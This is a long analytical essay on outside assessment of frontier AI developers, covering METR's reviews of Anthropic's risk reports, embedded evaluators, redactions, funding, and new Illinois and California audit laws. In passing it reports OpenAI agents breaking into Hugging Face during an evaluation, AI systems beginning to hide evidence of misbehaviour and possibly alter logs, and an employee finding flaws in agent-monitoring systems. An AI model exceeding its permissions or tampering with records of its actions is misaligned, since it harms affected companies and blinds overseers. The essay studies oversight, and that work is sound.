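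METR worked on the review from March 6 to April 27 and found one clear factual error. One of the five employees had never answered that the model was below the threshold. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after the follow-up, and one did not answer directly. METR had made the same mistake in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers. It learned otherwise only from non-public correspondence, so a careful reader of the published documents would have repeated the mistake.

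METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so METR's updated review drops both issues and rates the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. METR kept its objections to the reasoning, because the revision would describe the survey accurately but wouldn't make it better evidence. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

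A review that starts earlier can improve the evidence itself, as it did with OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments. In October 2025, METR, one of the outside reviewers, published its recommendations and what OpenAI had done about them.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The objection about partial automation soon mattered in practice. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, alongside its review of the August report. METR did the work between August 12 and October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It received scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys. According to thezvi, it also held about 15 interviews, covering many topics but not the most sensitive ones, and submitted a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information entirely.

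METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

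METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. The February argument had left out this kind of speed-up. The speed-up shows that research can accelerate a good deal without full automation, but it does not show that Opus 4.6 was more dangerous than Anthropic claimed.

The estimate also shows why METR's verdict on the threshold was only that Anthropic's models might have crossed it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If research is moving at 2 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to

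1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

which falls just short. A total speed-up of 2.25 times would reach the threshold exactly, and that is well within METR's range. This simple sum assumes that the contributions of AI and other causes add together, and METR's estimate is for October, whereas the August report covered models up to July. But no reading of the numbers makes the answer obvious.

METR gave reasons to doubt its own figures. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it could overstate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. In informal Slack polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, much as it had treated the February survey.

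The review team saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A team with three weeks instead of eleven might have published one of the earlier views.

This assessment is harder for the public to check than the earlier ones. In March, METR could report that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. In November, METR had seen far more, but Anthropic's redactions meant it could show readers only the weaker part of its case. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis by the company within weeks.

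### When the assessor builds the case

A reviewer of a developer's risk report works from questions the developer chose. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR instead chose the questions and wrote the argument itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which examined whether AI agents the companies use internally could cause harm by operating outside the company's control.

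The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16. The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence. METR organised its six main findings around what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and what opportunities they had. It wrote a private report for each company. According to METR (2026), the companies could then decide which non-public evidence it could disclose, but they had no editorial control. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report notes otherwise.

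This approach lets an assessor raise a danger that a developer never mentioned and put the same questions to several companies. But covering four companies in one month leaves METR less time for each than it had for Anthropic alone in the autumn, and the findings describe agents the companies were using by mid-March. METR's argument should also be reviewed as much as Anthropic's. Two organisations have examined Anthropic's reasoning once METR reviews it, but an argument METR writes itself may have had no outside check.

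In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on September 30. He also discussed similar risks from AI agents across the industry and how to better anticipate future incidents.

Some conclusions about such an incident are easier to check than others. Anyone with the same records can repeat an investigator's count of how many agents took part, but any account of the agents' motives is an inference from what they wrote and did. Neither the count nor the account of motives establishes how likely a similar attack is in future, which a risk report has to include. Still, an incident can overturn an assumption in a risk report more decisively than a reviewer's doubts can, because nobody can dismiss it as hypothetical.

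In July, METR had published a list of questions that outsiders should answer after such an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. In October, it warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what their systems do as carefully as their most critical security systems. If an agent can alter the logs, even an investigator with full access to them may reach the wrong conclusion.

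### Compared with the procedures tested in science

The repliCATS groups and METR's reviewers do similar work, in that both read a claim, look for weaknesses, discuss it and revise their opinions. The procedures differ in most other respects:

| Feature | repliCATS groups | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Usually four to seven people, sometimes in several groups | One small team at one organisation |
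| First estimate | Private, before seeing other people's | None published |
| Form of the verdict | A probability with lower and upper bounds | "Agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain" |
| Written reasons | Brief comments | A detailed list, graded by severity |
| Discussion | With the other judges | With the developer, and within the team |
| Final verdict | A formula combines private estimates | One text for the whole team |
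| Later scoring | Against replications | None |

The written reasons are the clear strength of METR's reviews. A developer can act on the objection that a survey's lowest answer is "below 50%", but not on a bare estimate that its claim has a 60% chance of being true. The reasons also let outsiders check METR's thinking for mistakes. But detailed reasons do not prove accuracy. In the repliCATS workshop, the range of reasons people gave explained only a small part of how accurate they were.

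METR's reviewers are more exposed to anchoring. They start with a draft that already states the developer's conclusion, and in the first two reviews they also received the internal review near the start. They then discuss their objections with the developer. The number of issues fell after each of these exchanges, which could be because the developer fixed its report or supplied missing facts, or because it talked the reviewers out of sound objections. Publishing both versions of a review helps readers tell which happened, but even the first version follows weeks of correspondence.

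METR could fairly argue against bringing in several rival teams, because every additional person who reads an unredacted report could leak it, and few outsiders have both the skills and the company's trust. But without adding readers, METR could have each of its existing reviewers write down a private verdict before the team talks and another at the end.

Scripps News reports that METR's staff disagreed among themselves over the November findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR, as quoted by thezvi, wrote that Anthropic's threshold appeared to have been crossed already, a stronger conclusion than the one in METR's review. It would be useful to know the range of staff views, because readers can't tell whether she was an outlier or half the staff agreed with her.

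A number for the overall chance of a catastrophe would look more precise than it is, but many of the steps behind that rating are ordinary questions that people can forecast. METR criticised Anthropic's survey because an answer of "below 50%" could mean 1% or 49%. METR's own "agree" has a similar weakness, since a reader cannot tell whether METR thinks there is a 2% or a 20% chance that the claim is wrong.

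The lack of scoring is the hardest gap to close, because a claim such as "the risk is very low" may never have a clear outcome. Still, METR has advised Anthropic to make more predictions about how its models will perform, and METR could do the same in its own reviews. Its view that nothing major will hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months would be a good place to start. If METR gave that view a probability and defined what would count as a slowdown, anyone with the later data could calculate a Brier score in November 2027.

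## Who chooses, pays and edits the assessors

METR could review Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. Auditors in other fields have worked on similar terms. In one of those fields, researchers measured how honestly auditors report when the company they audit no longer chooses or pays them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

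The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally, each plant picks a private auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants to see whether auditors would report differently under other rules. For 233 plants, drawn at random, they made four changes:

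- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had other technicians repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

The remaining 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors typically reported readings just below the limit.

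A clean report under the ordinary system was therefore very weak evidence that a plant complied. Auditors passed 93 of every 100 plants, but only 41 complied. Even if all 41 passed, only 44% of the clean reports were correct, barely above the 41% chance that a plant picked at random complied.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the false reports under the ordinary system were not simply the result of it attracting dishonest people.

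A plant could get this result without bribing anyone, because an auditor who reported a violation could expect the plant to hire someone else the next year. AI developers also choose their assessors, and there are so few leading developers that losing the goodwill of one would hurt an assessor badly.

The comparison has limits, though. An assessor can rerun a sample of a developer's tests, much as a technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can check a developer's "low" risk rating by repeating a measurement. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random, whereas few organisations can review a frontier developer's risk report. Assessors of AI companies also publish much of their work under their own names, and having a public reputation to lose probably makes them more honest than Gujarat's auditors were.

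The Gujarat experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic still chose METR, and no second team repeats a random sample of METR's work. Changing only who pays can't be expected to produce the whole improvement seen in Gujarat.

### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, third-party assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

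Six days after the pledge, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Faculty, an AI business Accenture bought this year, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Both companies remain free to work with others under the deal, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes.

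The METR arrangement is more fully worked out. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

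Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from the evaluators. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it says it generally tries to share details when they really matter, after internal approval (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes these terms). Withholding the architecture could matter a good deal because METR has often relied on reading a model's chain of thought, and the architecture partly determines how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

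METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they cover. METR has also promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

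The six work under binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This fits the general practice described in METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), which has six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Such isolation reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents most of METR's experts from checking the team's reasoning before publication.

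METR is the only organisation at the top of a three-tier system that Anthropic is building. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly |
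| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which METR has not covered. Anthropic would have to approve an unfavourable review before anyone outside could read it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

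Anthropic gives its newer partners less access and less freedom to publish until they have shown that they can keep secrets and do the work. Amodei's pledge of publication without editorial control is therefore not yet met for all of Anthropic's evaluators. A trial period is reasonable for access to secrets but harder to justify for publishing conclusions, since a new evaluator can state that it found a safeguard inadequate without explaining how to defeat it.

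Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought. Hugging Face has relevant experience from being attacked by AI agents, but Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to run their models, so it has a commercial interest in how fast the industry grows.

By mid-October, OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedding evaluators, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

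### What the right to redact can cover

In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) counted five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR thought one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

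In the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, by contrast, the redactions covered most of METR's best evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in the narrow categories it announced in October. METR had begun the work in August, so older terms may have applied. The next report by the embedded team should show whether the narrower rule makes a difference.

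Anthropic's reason has some merit. Anyone judging whether AI is dangerously speeding up research needs to know how the company does its research and how much faster it now goes, and a competitor would want the same information. A report on safeguards against weapons requests could omit the technical details and still contain most of its evidence, but a report on research speed may not be able to.

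Because METR has the right to describe the redactions, readers can learn that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it themselves. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is more independent. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in *Financial Express*, proposes that a separate reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold when disclosure could cause harm. The published version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. Such a reviewer could also decide what counts as a trade secret, where the company has more to gain from a broad definition.

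### The dispute over publication

The October terms followed difficult negotiations. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people familiar with the talks, cited by Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). By October 8, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

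The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. One of the people said the proposed precautions included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But staff are less likely to speak frankly when a colleague is watching. An evaluator confined to one company would have more to lose by offending it, and could not compare its practices with those of others, as METR did in its risk report on four developers.

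Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions.

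In these replies, the companies did not specify who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that lets a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, it can control much of a report without approving the rest. The companies' replies and the anonymous accounts could both be accurate, since the positions were changing within days and differed between evaluators.

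A developer can influence an assessment in ways other than redaction. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

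METR and Redwood stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Readers usually can't tell when an assessor has softened a paragraph to keep being invited, though they can learn that a company has redacted one. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, which a contract guaranteeing the right to publish would not remove.

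### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On October 1, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people, named in press reports as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI later said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no more specific reason.

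Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

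The two accounts may contradict each other less than they seem to. An employee could break a rule about confidential information while telling an assessor something important about safety, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rules in force at the time and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

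Whatever the reason, OpenAI employees now have grounds to be careful when METR asks them questions. The three researchers wrote that the company's statements about the case had discouraged open disagreement there. A cautious employee could give a short answer or refer the question to a lawyer, and METR couldn't tell what it had missed.

Companies could reduce this danger by stating in advance what staff may share with an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Anthropic's terms partly do so by naming the excluded categories and letting staff treat METR's team as colleagues on everything else. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with their staff. But private interviews protect employees only if the company can't work out from the published report who said what, and that is hard to prevent when only a few people know a fact.

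### Who should pay

In September, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", and more than 200 had eventually signed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their conditions include that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. The signatories also want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

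Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Anthropic's models. A report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage for the evaluation. It may be, but Accenture got that knowledge by selling the kind of product it will now assess.

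The fee may be less of a problem than it looks, because Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion and the company as a whole does not depend on Anthropic, though the managers who run the evaluation might. Nothing published suggests that the fee depends on the findings. Even if it does not, Anthropic can still choose someone else next time, which is also a weakness of Gujarat's ordinary system. A long contract that Anthropic could not cancel over an unwelcome report would offer more protection than a ban on fees that depend on the findings.

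Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out this contradiction, although paying for a flawed arrangement now may well be better than waiting for a good one.

Each source of money creates a different dependence:

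| Who pays | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | An unwelcome report may cost the assessor its next contract |
| Donors | METR | Donors may share interests or views with a developer, or stop giving |
| Government | The UK's AI Security Institute | Ministers may change the institute's priorities or cut its budget |
| A pooled levy on developers | None of the assessors of frontier AI discussed here | Whoever distributes the money may favour the industry or the government |

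METR is funded by gifts from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK institute, according to Tom's Hardware. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its *Featured Research* lists its reviews and its Hugging Face investigation as work for which it accepts no compensation, but adds that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided free access and tokens. That help has value because long tests on the newest models are expensive and an assessor can't buy access to an unreleased model elsewhere.

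David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but that addresses only part of the concern, because people can also be biased towards a company if they share its view of the world or have friends there. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of independence, especially its statement in November that the company's models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not. A critic could reply that people in METR's circle are inclined to think AI is powerful, so this finding fitted their beliefs. An assessor from a different background would be the best test of both suspicions.

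A pooled levy comes closest to the central fund in Gujarat. Each developer would pay regardless of what its assessor concluded, and someone else would choose the assessor. There should be enough money. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year per company. The obstacle is that somebody must have the authority to collect the levy and assign the assessors, and developers who pay voluntarily could stop. A levy would solve only half the problem if developers still picked their own assessors.

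### Small teams, goodwill and borrowed credibility

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up, because employee-level access gives it as much to read as an employee has. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

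Random sampling is the best answer to this, and Gujarat's checkers also repeated only some of the measurements. If a team examines a random share f of a company's records, and k of the records reveal a problem, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

A team of six that reads 5% of the records has a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20 bad ones, but only a 5% chance of finding a single bad one. It can therefore detect widespread carelessness fairly well but will probably miss a single serious failure. These odds hold only if the team can draw its sample from a complete list and recognise a bad record.

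Small teams can do better when they know where to look. Earlier in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This shows that one skilled person can find faults a company has missed, but it doesn't show what share of the existing faults the employee found.

The objection that assessors depend on developers' goodwill is harder to answer. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic volunteered for its arrangement with METR and has named no penalty for ending it. Publicity gives METR some protection, because Anthropic would have to explain why it had sent the evaluators away. A developer also gets little benefit from an assessor nobody believes, as Faculty's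 chief executive, Marc Warner, implied when he told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. But these pressures are weakest on a company with something serious to hide, which may prefer an awkward news story to a damaging report.

Evaluators can also make a company look safer than their findings justify. A company can announce that outsiders have an office in its building long before those outsiders have published anything, and many people will hear only the announcement. METR states what it did not examine, which helps careful readers, such as those who compare its summary on Opus 5.5 with the claim about external testing in Anthropic's system card, but does less for everyone else. A developer could quote the assessor's main reservation whenever it mentions the assessment, which would do the developer no harm if the reservation were minor.

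The alternative to imperfect outside review is often no outside review. METR's questions in 2025 led Anthropic to correct its account of how training had affected the chain of thought. The correction was useful regardless of how much credit Anthropic got for inviting METR. The objection that companies gain credit by inviting reviewers is strongest when an evaluator has found nothing and can't say how thoroughly it was able to look.

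### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators want people inside who can notice dangerous decisions early.

The comparison with bank examiners holds fairly well for access. Both kinds of examiner can follow decisions as staff make them instead of reading a finished account months later. Both also risk growing too close to the people they see every day. Krell points out that bank examiners work in larger teams, rotate between posts and follow procedures built up over decades. Anthropic has not said whether METR's six examiners will rotate.

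METR's team lacks the legal powers of bank examiners. A bank cannot choose its examiners, send them away or withhold its most important records, and regulators can order it to change its conduct. In the United States, the main regulator of national banks gets most of its money from fees that those banks must pay. This pooled levy is tolerable because a bank that dislikes its examiners must still pay it.

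METR has more freedom to publish than bank examiners, who normally keep their findings confidential, partly because a warning about a weak bank could start a run on it. Examiners don't need to publish to be effective because they can act on what they find. METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it can tell the public, and redactions weaken it more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

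Examiners can fail even when they have legal powers. The Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and concluded that its own supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. An evaluator embedded at an AI company could also spot a danger in time but have no means of stopping it.

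## Laws and standards for assessors

METR's team works inside Anthropic under an agreement that Anthropic could end. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), gives auditors a legal right to see the developer's evidence.

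### What the laws require

The Illinois law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model's contribution must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

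The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the thresholds, and the law sets no maximum level of risk. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also require developers to publish a framework and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same template. But neither New York nor California has an equivalent of the Illinois audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out.

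Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the New York and California laws because all of them generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also sets standards for the tests themselves. Evaluations must show internal validity (the score reflects the model rather than a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

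California's newer laws are mainly about auditors. SB 813, which became law in September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to select and regulate "independent verification organizations". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who authored SB 813, calls its framework voluntary. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
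|---|---|---|
| Who must be assessed | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody |
| Who qualifies as an assessor | A third party with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | Under SB 813, an organisation that the state designates for its expertise in assessing AI risks |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result | Verification organisations must be independent of the companies they assess, and the register has its own standards |
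| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days of the company receiving the report | Each designated organisation reports yearly to the agency and the Legislature |
| Penalty for the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None for declining an assessment |
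| Start | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, if later | SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the agency must act by January 1, 2028 |

### How much the Illinois audit can reveal

The Illinois independence test uses the term "financial interest", which the law does not define. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly fail, but a company such as Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, is a harder case. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which was the main weakness of Gujarat's ordinary audit system.

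The right of access is stronger than anything METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, because the developer cannot decline. But developers may make auditors read documents on the premises and forbid notes and copies, which would make a long technical record hard to check. The law refers to "materials" and does not mention interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that it needs interviews, since written records often leave out how a test was run.

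The company makes the redactions, on grounds that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The audit provisions don't give the auditor the right METR has to say publicly whether the redactions were justified. Even state officials receive a redacted copy. The law exempts "any unredacted version" in their possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But under the law as written, it is possible that nobody outside the company and the audit firm will read a full report.

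The fines are small relative to revenue. A first fine of $1 million would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity from a critical report is probably a stronger incentive, which makes the redactions more important.

Yearly audits also fit poorly with how often developers release models. Anthropic published the system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each report to state the conditions under which it stops being valid, which Illinois does not require.

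### Following a policy and having a good one

A company can follow its safety policy exactly and still be dangerous if the policy is weak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. Suppose a policy requires the company to test, before releasing any new model, whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A compliance reviewer checks that the tests took place and that the right people saw the results. An adequacy reviewer asks whether the tests could have revealed the danger and whether the company's threshold is strict enough.

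METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to adequacy reviews, because METR says whether it agrees that the risk is low. The Illinois audit is mainly about compliance. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. If a developer loosens a threshold, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the new threshold is safe.

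The section that the auditor checks also forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that it has to examine the company's published risk ratings too. However, the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a rating such as "low" is hard to prove false. Anthropic's February claim about automated research would probably not have violated the ban, since METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion. How the clause applies in practice will depend on auditors and the Illinois Attorney General, who alone can enforce the law.

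Checking compliance is easier only if the policy is specific. Homewood and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. The company complies with that clause whether or not it seeks input. Auditing only compliance may even reward vague policies, because they are easier to follow. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with commitments that state what the company will do if a given condition occurs.

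They also describe how a reviewer could turn a broad aim into a checklist. In their invented example, the aim is to keep a safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The company might name two people to monitor it, keep a procedure for escalating incidents, sort feedback from users, review the possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. A reviewer can answer yes or no to each item by looking at a sample of records. But a company could do all five and its safety case could still be wrong, for instance because the people at the meetings share a mistaken assumption.

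Compliance reviews still have the advantage that their findings can be checked. An auditor can establish whether a meeting took place, but nobody may ever learn whether a risk was truly "low". Two auditors with the same records should usually agree, and a third can determine who was right when they do not.

### Who is competent to do the work

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that might carry out compliance reviews. These are four of their five criteria:

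| Kind of firm | Expertise in AI | Managing risk | Compliance reviews | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High |
| AI evaluators such as METR | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

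The ratings are judgements from May 2025 by a group that included a METR employee. Accenture has since bought Faculty, so it has more AI expertise than the table's rating for consulting firms suggests. But firms experienced in auditing still tend to know little about frontier AI, and vice versa. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of expertise, for example by having an accounting firm hire AI specialists as subcontractors.

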